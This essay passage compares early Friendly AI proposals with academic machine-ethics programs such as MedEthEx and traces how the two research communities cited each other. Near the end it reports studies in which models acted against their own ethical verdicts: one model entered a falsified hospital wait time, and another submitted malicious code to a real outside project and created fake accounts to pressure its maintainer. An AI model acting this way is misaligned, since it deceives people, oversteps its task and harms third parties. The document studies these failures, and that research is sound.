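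Yudkowsky felt "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that anything he could imagine going wrong with it should also look wrong to the AI, given what the AI knew about fallible programmers. That is some evidence for the design, but the errors most likely to survive are the ones he could not imagine.

### What the plan leaves out

The book contains no algorithm for the hardest steps. The AI can use Bayes' theorem to divide its confidence among the explanations it is considering, but the theorem doesn't supply those explanations. The AI can learn from the misspelled label only if it can already form the idea of a person who meant to type something else. Yudkowsky drew diagrams with boxes for goals such as fulfilling users' requests, and warned that the diagrams resembled the AI's thoughts only as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. He referred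 readers to a companion work on general intelligence for an account of how the AI would acquire concepts.

The plan therefore assumes an AI that already understands people quite well. Yudkowsky considered this reasonable, since an AI that could not learn ordinary concepts would be too limited to need a moral education of this kind. But he thought a young AI's predictions about shapers were more likely to be useless, or right only by luck, than useful. He worried that they might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very rapidly, in which case the deepest lessons might come too late.

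As a partial remedy for a very immature system, *Creating Friendly AI* suggested attaching explanations in ordinary language to the system's early goals, with a note saying "In case of Singularity, break glass". If the AI suddenly became far more intelligent, it could read what its programmers had meant. These explanations would be better than nothing, but the AI would be interpreting them when nobody could check its interpretation.

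It would also be hard to tell whether the AI had learned to aim at the right thing. An AI that wants to be Friendly and an AI that wants its programmers to type "You have been Friendly" would both accept corrections and ask sensible questions while the programmers controlled the keyboard. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He warned that a system might attach numbers called probabilities to its goals but actually pursue whatever events raised or lowered those numbers, and he wrote that calling a number a probability does not make it one. He described what the right kind of AI would be thinking, but his teaching plan includes no test that would distinguish that AI from a good imitation.

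Nobody built such an AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky called his central conclusion very tentative and hoped it would be firmer once people were building research systems. MedEthEx did learn from its four cases, and anyone can check the result, though what it learned was far simpler.

### What changed in 2004

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave a new account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. He used "volition" to mean what people would want if they understood their situation better. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense Fred wants box B.

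The AI would apply the same idea to all of humanity. It would try to predict what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point that could be replaced with something better, based on humanity's predicted wishes.

In Creating Friendly AI (2001), the programmers' own ethics were to serve as a temporary approximation until the AI could work out something less dependent on them. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He still spoke of teaching the AI, but it now had to learn how to predict people's volition. If a young AI found the predictions too chaotic, it would set the problem aside and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in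 a controlled way, instead of guessing.

He still preferred structure over content. He wrote that working on structure instead of arguing about the right moral principles had helped his younger self find a solution, although his first theory was "not even close" to right. He also had a new explanation for why a list of principles would fail. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the programmers copy only ten, the AI will ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

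The new paper was also blunter about how training could go wrong. Yudkowsky later recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he had talked about Friendly AI as something to do just to be sure. By 2004 he was warning that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Every smiling person in its training would have fitted both the goal its programmers intended and the one it learned. He regarded preventing such failures as the hard part of Friendly AI, but left the technical side of the problem out of the paper.

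## What each method does with a wrong, ambiguous or missing example

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI's programmers to make mistakes, and ethicists who judge training cases make them too. Sometimes a verdict is wrong. Even when every verdict is right, the examples may fit several concepts, or their descriptions may leave out something that matters. A machine that has learned to give the right verdict may still not act on it. The academic systems and the seed AI plan handle these problems very differently.

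### A wrong verdict

MedEthEx learned from only four cases, so it is easy to work out how one wrong verdict would affect it. In the third training case, the correct verdict was that the doctor should try again with a patient who denies he has cancer. Suppose someone entered the opposite verdict by mistake.

The difference in favour of the supposedly better action, for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order, changes from (2, 2, −2) to (−2, −2, 2). The four cases are still consistent with one another, so the learner has no reason to reject any of them. If it constrains as few duties as possible, as Anderson and colleagues describe, it arrives at three clauses:

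| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | ≥ 3 |
| 2 | Any | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 |
| 3 | Any | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 |

The rule no longer includes harm. In four of the 18 possible cases, MedEthEx would now advise doctors to accept a refusal they ought to challenge. Two of these cases involve severe harm. If a false rumour led a woman to refuse a vaccine against a deadly disease, MedEthEx would advise her doctor to accept her refusal.

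Two of the four errors follow from the bad verdict itself. If the doctor should accept a doubtful refusal when some harm and some benefit are at stake, he should also accept one when only the harm is at stake. The two severe errors occur because the learner leaves harm out of its conditions. A learner that stayed closer to its examples would give no answer in those cases.

Only some further cases would expose the mistake. Suppose an ethicist adds a case of doubtful refusal in which treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit, and correctly says that the doctor should try again. No set of clauses of this kind can fit both this verdict and the reversed one in the chemotherapy case, because any clause that favours trying again here also favours it there. Training fails, so the designers learn that one of their verdicts is wrong, but not which one.

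If the next case is instead that of the woman and the deadly disease, the learner can fit the right verdict without conflict by concluding that harm justifies a second attempt only when the harm is severe. This corrects the two worst errors but not the other two. The new rule looks sensible, so an ethicist who read it might not suspect that it rests on a mistake.

GenEth would detect two cases with identical descriptions and opposite verdicts, and would prompt the ethicist to explain the difference. But an ethicist who trusted both verdicts might then invent a distinction to justify the wrong one. A bad ruling does less damage in SIROCCO, since the engineer reads it and can disagree. Guarini's network might give the right verdict on a mislabeled case if it had trained on many similar cases with correct labels, or it might learn the wrong label exactly, and its verdicts alone would not show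 why. A machine that learns from praise would become more likely to repeat whatever its trainer had wrongly praised.

The seed AI was supposed to treat a verdict as something that a fallible person had typed. Suppose it is already 90 per cent confident that the doctor should try again with the man who denies his cancer, and it thinks that its teacher gets one verdict in 20 wrong. She types that the doctor should accept the refusal. The chance that she is wrong is then

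(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

which is surely enough doubt for the AI to ask her about it. But if it had started with no opinion either way, the chance would be only 5 per cent, and it would probably have believed her. So a model of the teacher's errors helps a pupil who has some other reason to expect a different answer. With four cases and three duties, MedEthEx had no such reason, and could not have caught the mistake even with a model of its teachers.

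Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to overcome much deeper errors than this. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, these included programmers' mistakes about goals, the structure of the goal system and the philosophy behind it. In the 2002 mailing-list discussion, Yudkowsky set the standard that another team's AI should reach a good outcome "regardless of what their programmers started out believing". He thought this would require the programmers to give the AI an understanding of how people argue about morality. None of the academic systems attempted anything like this. However, the plan depends heavily on the AI learning this correctly, since an AI that misunderstood how people argue would "correct" the wrong things.

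Yudkowsky also wrote that by the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, it must already regard those goals as possibly wrong and believe that its programmers usually know better. Before then, programmers who discover that it has learned something wrong can just change it. MedEthEx never comes near being able to resist changes, so its designers had no such deadline for correcting mistakes.

### Examples that fit more than one concept

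AI researchers have long told a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the rest correctly. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photographs and found it no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the empty forest ones from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

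Holding back half the photographs for testing did not help, because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training ones. A thousand more pictures from the same days would not have helped either. A few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have been enough, if somebody had thought to take them.

The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no first-hand source. In some, the network learns to recognize how a laboratory developed the film, or the time of day from the shadows. In others, it has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s, though those researchers had chosen their photographs to avoid the problem. Yudkowsky called the story a parable that might or might not be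 fact. The problem it illustrates is real, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the story exaggerates it and that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals are a bigger worry.

Yudkowsky used the story to make a point about goals. In a 2006 draft chapter, he applied it to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who had complained that the symposium on machine ethics neglected reinforcement learning. Hibbard proposed that researchers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward the machines and unhappiness would punish them. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

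Hibbard objected that he had never suggested using the army's sort of neural network, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied that even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the army's photographs, and that this result looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. He added that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have occasion to tell it that they do not count. Once it could make them, the smiley faces would far outnumber the few programmers frowning in disapproval.

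The useful part of the exchange is the distinction between telling things apart and sorting them as somebody wishes. Any competent program can tell a smiling person from a smiley face because the pictures differ, but the pictures don't determine which of them belong in the group marked "good". To show this, Yudkowsky listed a training set with three smiles marked good and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars marked bad. The mature AI then encounters two new smiles, three smiley faces, and an assortment of animals, boats, galaxies and tiny factories. It could put only the two smiles in the good group, or include the smiley faces as well, and either choice agrees with every label it has received.

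The number of ways to sort cases into good and bad doubles with each additional case. A picture made of four black or white pixels can take 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. After a teacher has labelled ten of the forms, 2⁶ = 64 ways still fit the labels, and a learner can't tell by intelligence alone which one the teacher had in mind.

Hibbard thought the scenario was inconsistent because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a human from a smiley face. He also argued that people agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify molecular smiley faces as they do, as not human. By then he had given up hard-wiring. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by agreement from the people it already recognised. He accepted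 Yudkowsky's point that it was better to speak of classifying things the way humans do than of recognising them accurately.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. If signs of agreement are the reward, he suggested, the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" His objection holds, because a consensus can reward a machine only through some signal that people give, and that signal may not match the consensus. But Hibbard reasonably wanted a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must fail, either at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky offered examples and an appeal to how such systems behave in practice.

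The objection about signals also applies to Yudkowsky's own earlier plan, in which the label was a typed sentence. He answered it with contrasts such as the corrected spelling mistake, but programmers could supply only the contrasts they thought of.

The narrowness of the academic systems is an advantage here. MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, so its designers could list every case on which two candidate rules disagree and ask an ethicist to judge each one. Nobody can do that for photographs of forests, let alone for everything a superintelligence might build.

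### A feature the learner cannot represent

MedEthEx's scale for nonmaleficence measures only harm to the patient. If a man with tuberculosis refuses treatment because of long-standing religious beliefs, his case receives the same scores as that of the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, even though he may infect his children. MedEthEx therefore recommends accepting his decision.

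If his doctor notices the omission and counts the danger to the children as part of the harm, the recommendation stays the same, because the harm is already at the top of the scale and the clause for accepting a fully autonomous refusal does not depend on harm. The doctor can get MedEthEx to recommend a second attempt only by falsely entering that the refusal is not fully autonomous.

Anderson and colleagues did not think three duties were enough for everything. They hoped to add justice, and they expected law, business and journalism each to need its own set. An ethicist who saw the problem of the children could add a duty to protect other people, and GenEth would prompt for one if somebody entered both religious refusals with different verdicts. Unless someone adds that duty, the program answers the tuberculosis case as it answers the others.

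SIROCCO's restricted vocabulary can also leave out a relevant fact, but the engineer still knows the fact and can look for it in the rulings. To add a missing fact, Guarini would have had to redescribe his cases and retrain the network. With Delphi or a later language model, the doctor could mention the children in a sentence. This is an advance, although the model's answer still has to reflect that they matter.

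Adding a feature also means adding a term that somebody has to interpret. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, thinks this defeats the usual approaches, and he uses GenEth as his example. His argument has three branches:

- If programmers fix the meaning of a moral term strictly, the machine will do things that almost nobody accepts. A robot that must never initiate physical force could not pull someone off an unsafe bridge.
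- If they leave the machine free to interpret the term, it may find a convenient loophole. Arvan's human example is a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and reasons that he did not kill him, but merely didn't help.
- If the machine learns the meaning from how people behave, it will learn their thefts and murders as well, and may be better at them.

Arvan's worry is serious when a robot calculates its own GenEth scores, because the robot has to work out what counts as imminent harm in each case. It applies less when an ethicist enters the scores, because a person has already made that judgment with ordinary human flexibility. Arvan proposes that machines do what he believes people do, which is to imagine different pasts and futures and keep renegotiating with others what a principle requires. Interpretation would then be a continuing process, closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than to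 anything in GenEth.

Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to form new concepts from experience instead of relying on a finished list of features. Its programmers would write code only for the lowest level, which he compared to the visual cortex built into the human brain. If this worked, the AI could notice the children in the tuberculosis case even if no one had planned for them. He warned that pouring experience into a program does not automatically produce intelligence, and that this idea was already too common in AI. The plan therefore requires the ability to form new concepts, which the academic systems lacked.

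### Giving the right answer without acting on it

Hibbard's charge of inconsistency wrongly assumes that a machine that made smiley faces would have to be confused about them. A superintelligence could understand that its makers wanted happy people, predict that they would be horrified, and carry on, because what its makers wanted was never its goal. Greater intelligence would help it understand their intention but would not motivate it to act on that intention.

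Programmers have to write a young AI's goals before there is any superintelligence to consult, so they cannot just tell it to do what they mean and rely on its intelligence to work that out. If they instruct it to become Friendly once it is clever enough, they must still use their own limited understanding to choose the criteria by which it recognises Friendliness. If those criteria are slightly wrong, the mature AI may detect the mistake but have no goal of correcting it. It may still be possible to write a good first set of goals, but programmers cannot put off the whole job until the AI is able to help.

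*Creating Friendly AI* addressed this problem directly, since external reference semantics was intended to make the AI care what its programmers meant. The academic systems mostly avoid the problem because they are simple. The Andersons' robot has no other goal that could override its ranking of actions, and SIROCCO and Guarini's network do not act at all. A machine that develops good habits practises actions instead of verdicts, which should help, though it may have learned to behave well only where it expects a reward.

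The question has practical importance for language models because they can both discuss ethics and act. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between what a model says a person should do and what it does when placed in that person's role. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital receives a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

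In the scenarios that passed the study's screening, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which could explain part of the gap between its judgments and actions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also ran versions without the bonus or other temptation, and the gap was smaller.

Some models showed no detectable gap. The clearest comparison is between two models built on the same pretrained network, Llama-3.1, but given different later training. Meta's version had the gap, and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, did not. So later training can determine whether a model acts on its judgments, even when the pretraining is the same. Letting a model think about the stakes before acting also narrowed the gap, but it mainly moved the model towards the written rule, even in scenarios where following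 the rule would hurt someone who was not there.

A more alarming case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and no harm resulted.

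Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, and added statements and evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from each edited summary, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

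Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models clearly showed this mismatch between answers and actions.

While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was part of the simulation, so it would be too quick to conclude that it knew the attack was wrong and did not care. One reason it gave was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of real developers have. All the plainly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the models' answers favoured continuing the task, which they call a form of motivated reasoning. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about real harm. The models gave the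 right verdict when asked, but while working they often did not consider the question, or reasoned their way to a different answer.

This failure is a problem for a method that teaches by verdicts, and a test of answers, like GenEth's, would miss it completely. Testing actions is better, but the results may not hold outside the test. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement would last in other settings.

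### Running programs and an unbuilt plan

The academic systems covered a tiny part of ethics and relied on people to correct errors, but they were working programs, so researchers can determine exactly how reversing one verdict changes MedEthEx. Yudkowsky's plan took on much harder problems, but it was never built, so nobody can test how a reversed label would affect it.

In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky himself could not think offhand of a positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. In 2001 he had written that it should be possible to add external reference semantics to any existing AI system with explicitly stated goals. If so, a small trial on a program like MedEthEx would have been feasible, and it might have shown early on which parts of the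 idea worked.

| Method | Wrong verdict | Examples that fit several concepts | Missing feature | Right verdict, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Learn it until a conflicting case arrives | Choose a general rule that fits | An ethicist must add it | No gap in the robot, which acts on its ranking |
| SIROCCO | An engineer can read the ruling and disagree | Leaves the choice to the engineer | The engineer may notice it | Leaves action to people |
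| Guarini's network | May learn it or overrule it | Fits the labels without stating a concept | Needs new descriptions and retraining | Does not act |
| Developmental proposals | Strengthen a bad habit until feedback changes | Depend on varied experience | Depend on what the machine can perceive | Train actions, perhaps only for reward |
| *Creating Friendly AI* (never built) | Suspects a teacher's error and asks | Uses contrasts to find the intention | Forms a new concept, by a method left open | Tries to make the AI want what its teachers meant |

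## What the two communities read and cited of each other's work

Anyone trying Yudkowsky's idea on a program like MedEthEx would have needed to know both groups' work. There is little sign in the two groups' published references until 2007 that anyone did. Some of their members met that year, and in 2009 researchers on the Friendly AI side began to cite the academics, who eventually replied.

### Separate reading lists, 2001 to 2007

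Yudkowsky ended *Creating Friendly AI* with a list of relevant literature, including nine entries for novels and stories. The only works it lists as specifically about Friendly AI are two web essays, "Ethics for Machines" by J. Storrs Hall and a criticism of it by Peter Voss. The list omits at least three academic works on the subject that already existed: Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992), Gips's essay on the ethical robot (1995) and the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000).

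The list was a guide for readers, so Yudkowsky may have read more than he put in it. The formal references at the end of the current edition don't show whether he did, because somebody compiled them for a later reissue. They include a paper from 2002 and a web page accessed in 2012.

The academics' references have the same gap. Allen and colleagues' 2005 paper on artificial morality cited 12 works, including two by Danielson and one by Gips, but nothing from the Singularity Institute. Anderson and colleagues' first reason for building MedEthEx was to prevent harm from increasingly autonomous machines, a goal close to the institute's purpose. When the Andersons described MedEthEx and EthEl to a wider AI audience in 2007, they gave 37 references, including a play, a novel and a short story about robots or intelligent computers, but nothing from the institute.

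The two groups had more in common than these lists suggest. Allen and colleagues cited Axelrod and Hamilton on the evolution of cooperation, while Yudkowsky recommended popular books on the same subject by Matt Ridley and Douglas Hofstadter. Both groups also responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that humanity should give up certain dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. Yudkowsky thought this was impossible, and wrote that he would first like to see anyone who claimed they could do it get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. Instead, he proposed developing Friendly AI first. The Andersons also rejected Joy's solution and thought research in machine ethics was more realistic.

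Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of evolution and would not appear by itself in an AI that people had designed. The Andersons took a similar argument from the philosopher Eric Dietrich, that people may have evolved a tendency to behave unethically which machines need not share. This was a large part of the Andersons' answer to the fear that an ethical machine might later turn bad, but for Yudkowsky it addressed only a small part of the problem, because he worried more about badly chosen goals.

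The two communities had at least one personal link, Iva Smit. She co-edited a volume in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote with Yudkowsky, published a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in 2003. In 2004 she and Wallach co-edited the proceedings of a workshop with the same title as that volume, and in 2005 she was one of Allen's co-authors. She had therefore probably come across the idea of superintelligence, although the 2005 paper does not cite Bostrom.

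### Hibbard's submission

Hibbard tried to present a paper on superintelligence at the 2005 symposium on machine ethics. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) is labeled in its heading as submitted to the meeting, but AAAI did not list it in the published contents.

Hibbard argued that human societies have moved towards equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that superintelligent machines would end that rough equality. He wrote that a person can know about 200 others well, but a machine might know everybody and use that knowledge to predict and manipulate politics. He therefore wanted a public movement to regulate the values that designers give such machines. Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected regulators to choose unworkable theories of Friendly AI.

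Hibbard wanted a machine's goal to be people's long-term happiness, with priority for the least happy. He saw that a machine with this goal might kill people whose unhappiness it could not relieve. His solution was for the machine to keep counting them as maximally unhappy after their deaths, so that killing them would not advance its goal. This rule blocks one bad plan, and Hibbard had to foresee that plan to write the rule.

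Hibbard's paper addressed the Singularity Institute's main concern and was written for machine ethicists, but it cited almost nothing by either group. He listed Bostrom's 2003 paper but none of the earlier work on artificial moral agents. He also answered the objection that his machines would fill the world with smiling dolls, but attributed the objection only to "on-line discussions".

### Contact in 2007

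Wallach had already come across predictions about machines taking over. *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity*, an announcement by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, credits him with designing the first course on machine ethics, which he had taught twice at Yale. Lang wrote in a note in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* that Lang's 2002 paper was required reading for the course, and that it explained why some authorities feared machines would take over the world within 10 to 20 years.

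About 600 people attended the Singularity Institute's second Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* Wallach spoke about technological thresholds on the way to the Singularity, and Yudkowsky about three schools of thought on what the word means. A Hebrew blog post, *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), lists recordings of both talks and of a panel that included Wallach.

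Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, dated 2009, came out 14 months later, so ignorance of the institute cannot explain its treatment of Friendly AI. In a blog review also titled *Moral Machines* (2009), Bayesian Investor called the book mostly accurate about what the experts believed but complacent about superhuman AI, and thought it paid more attention to the near-term risks of software much less intelligent than people.

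On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2008) had explained why they concentrated on such software. They thought engineers were far from building robots as intelligent as people, and that nobody could know whether it would ever be possible. But less intelligent machines were already dangerous. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army had malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers.

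They assessed six ways to limit the harm robots might do. They thought it was almost certainly too late to keep robots unarmed or out of situations their designers could not predict. In their view, fixed rules or a single moral principle had a moderate chance of success, and educating a robot like a child was promising but needed technical breakthroughs. They expected empathy and emotions to help with all these forms of moral guidance. They did not discuss how a machine that rewrites itself could keep its goals, the central problem of *Creating Friendly AI*.

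### The papers of 2009

Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton wrote two short papers that took the Singularity Institute's concerns to an academic audience. One of them, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo, responded directly to Wallach, Allen and Smit and to Moor.

Some machine ethicists had suggested building artificial moral agents around consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results. Shulman and colleagues pointed out that such theories contain many "free variables", or choices that a designer must make and on which people's intuitions conflict. One is whether to maximise total or average happiness. If ten people each have a happiness of 5, the total is 50. If 15 people each have a happiness of 4, the total is higher, at 60, but the average is lower. Two utilitarian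 machines could therefore rank these populations differently even if both calculated perfectly.

Shulman and colleagues also compared a machine of human-level ability, built to follow one ethical theory, with people who profess the same theory. People who call themselves utilitarians usually also have ordinary loyalties and scruples, which may stop them from carrying the theory to its conclusion, but a machine might lack these. They concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. Wallach, who wanted moral machines to have some of people's emotional and social abilities, could have accepted much of this constructive criticism.

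Their other paper was about goal systems. The Friendly AI researchers Muehlhauser and Helm later cited it for the claim that the design of a goal system must be explicit to be safe. For the same claim, they cited an academic paper from the 2005 symposium by Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello on robots controlled by deontic logic.

### Whether a learner should be transparent

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, supported a similar preference with the example of a bank that uses a learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank keeps applicants' race out of the data, but its approval rate for black applicants still falls. If the program is a neural network, or the product of simulated evolution, it may be almost impossible to find out why. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of readable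 tests, is much easier to inspect, and an auditor might discover that it was using addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wanted people to be able to predict what such programs would do. They compared this with the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people write contracts knowing how courts will enforce them. They suspected that a self-improving AI's goals would be easier to keep predictable with methods based on probability theory than with simulated evolution, though they admitted that this was controversial.

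Lang, who later wrote as Chris Santos-Lang, took the opposite side. He defended neural networks and simulated evolution because he thought every age must be able to change its norms. He also thought that not being fully transparent and predictable had helped protect people from manipulation by criminals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wanted protection against manipulation, and gave the example of someone hiding a pistol from a baggage scanner by placing a specially shaped object beside it. But that scanner could well be a neural network, so being hard to understand does not by itself make a machine hard to fool.

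Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed with Lang that a machine should not fix the morality of its own time for ever. They imagined Archimedes building a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Random changes to the AI's values would not have helped, because most would be foolish. The builders would have needed a way for the AI to recognise moral progress that they could not see. Lang trusted search and variation to change a machine's morals, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted to understand the process first.

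Members of the same community took different sides in this disagreement. The Andersons also wanted a machine to justify its actions by a principle that people could read, as MedEthEx does, while Guarini's network stores its standards in its connection strengths, where people cannot read them. A programmer at the Singularity Institute would therefore have had good reason to prefer MedEthEx.

### Citations in both directions, 2011 and 2012

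In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser complained that members of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, showed surprisingly little interest in the academic literature on their favourite topics and rarely cited it. He wrote them an introduction to machine ethics with links to a dozen papers.

The Andersons published their collection *Machine Ethics* in the same year. They concentrated on adding ethical principles to machines, but they also included a chapter by J. Storrs Hall on self-improving machines. In 2001, Yudkowsky had listed an earlier essay by Hall.

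Muehlhauser and Helm gave the Friendly AI side's most detailed response to the academics in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which appeared in a volume Moor co-edited. They adopted the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up", cited *Moral Machines* on conflicts between rules, and quoted the Andersons' warning that a machine's programming cannot be vague.

They objected to teaching ethics by example for two reasons. A machine might learn the wrong principle because its training and test cases happened to share some irrelevant pattern, as in the story about the tanks. A superintelligent machine would also create situations so new that no earlier cases could have prepared it for them. Both objections are strong against proposals to control a superintelligence this way, but the academics whose systems they cited had much more limited machines in mind.

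But Muehlhauser and Helm had not looked closely at those systems. They counted McLaren's work among proposals for learning general principles from cases, although his system, SIROCCO, finds relevant precedents without deriving a general rule from them. They mentioned the MedEthEx research only under Ross's duties, in a list of moral theories they had no room to discuss. Yet MedEthEx was the clearest example of the method they were criticising. Its principle was explicit, as they recommended, but this did not prevent contradictions.

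They did not think writing down a familiar moral theory would be enough either. They imagined a very powerful genie that enforces whatever moral principles it is given, exactly and forever. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. A machine told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone.

They preferred to start from what people would want if they were better informed, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium, the idea the Andersons had borrowed from Rawls. The machine would still have to find out what people value now, and for this they suggested combining brain research with programs that infer preferences from people's choices, including inconsistent ones. So they rejected learning ethics from judged cases but still relied on learning from human behaviour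 as a first step.

In a footnote, they mentioned an earlier version of the method they rejected. The mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, had suggested in 1982 that a machine could study discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, then form consistent general theories from them. Good had thus anticipated both Yudkowsky's self-improving AI and the Andersons' learning program.

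The academics' replies were shorter. In a 2011 essay, Allen wrote that he was sceptical about the Singularity and that friendly AI would need "considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts". He added that the optimists among believers in the Singularity expected its machines to be essentially friendly. Yudkowsky was not one of these optimists, because he thought somebody would have to design friendliness.

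In a chapter of *Robot Ethics*, Allen and Wallach then answered the complaint that *Moral Machines* had neglected Friendly AI. The LessWrong post *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI* reproduces their reply. They described machine ethicists and the Singularity Institute's supporters as "two separate groups" concerned with the safety of robots and software. They agreed that a method for keeping an AI's goals stable would clearly be valuable for artificial moral agents, but asked whether anyone would develop one and what else would have to come first. They also welcomed further collaboration. The post's author commented that there was "not much to this".

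Later writers could draw on both literatures without commenting on it. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, for instance, cites Wallach and Allen, McLaren, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in a single passage.

### Why they stayed apart

The best-documented explanation, which Allen and Wallach gave themselves, is that the groups had different machines in mind. They contrasted computer scientists' conservative expectations with the more radical views of people who thought human-like and superhuman systems would arrive soon. In 2008 they had expected the next five to ten years to bring machines for limited settings such as finance, medicine and the home. They thought developers could try different methods in each setting and then combine the most successful ones in more sophisticated robots.

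That plan works only if early failures are small enough to learn from and the lessons still apply to more capable machines. Readers of the LessWrong post argued about this. One wanted to build and study an AI below human level before trying to make anything more powerful safe, and thought a sudden jump past the abilities of dogs and people was unlikely. Another replied that many of the lessons might not carry over. An AI more intelligent than its builders realised might also give them misleading information about itself.

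Wallach later gave another reason to doubt a sudden leap. In Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he objected that the idea depends on intelligence being a single thing that one system could have in full, whereas human intelligence has many forms and is largely collective. He listed common sense and understanding meaning among the abilities machines lacked. Machines have since improved greatly at both, but his objection does not depend on those examples.

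Bostrom and Yudkowsky criticized machine ethics for aiming too low. They argued that if machines were to become stronger, faster and more intelligent than people, the field had to seek "human-superior (not just human-equivalent) niceness". They still recommended *Moral Machines* as a comprehensive survey, one of the three further readings they listed.

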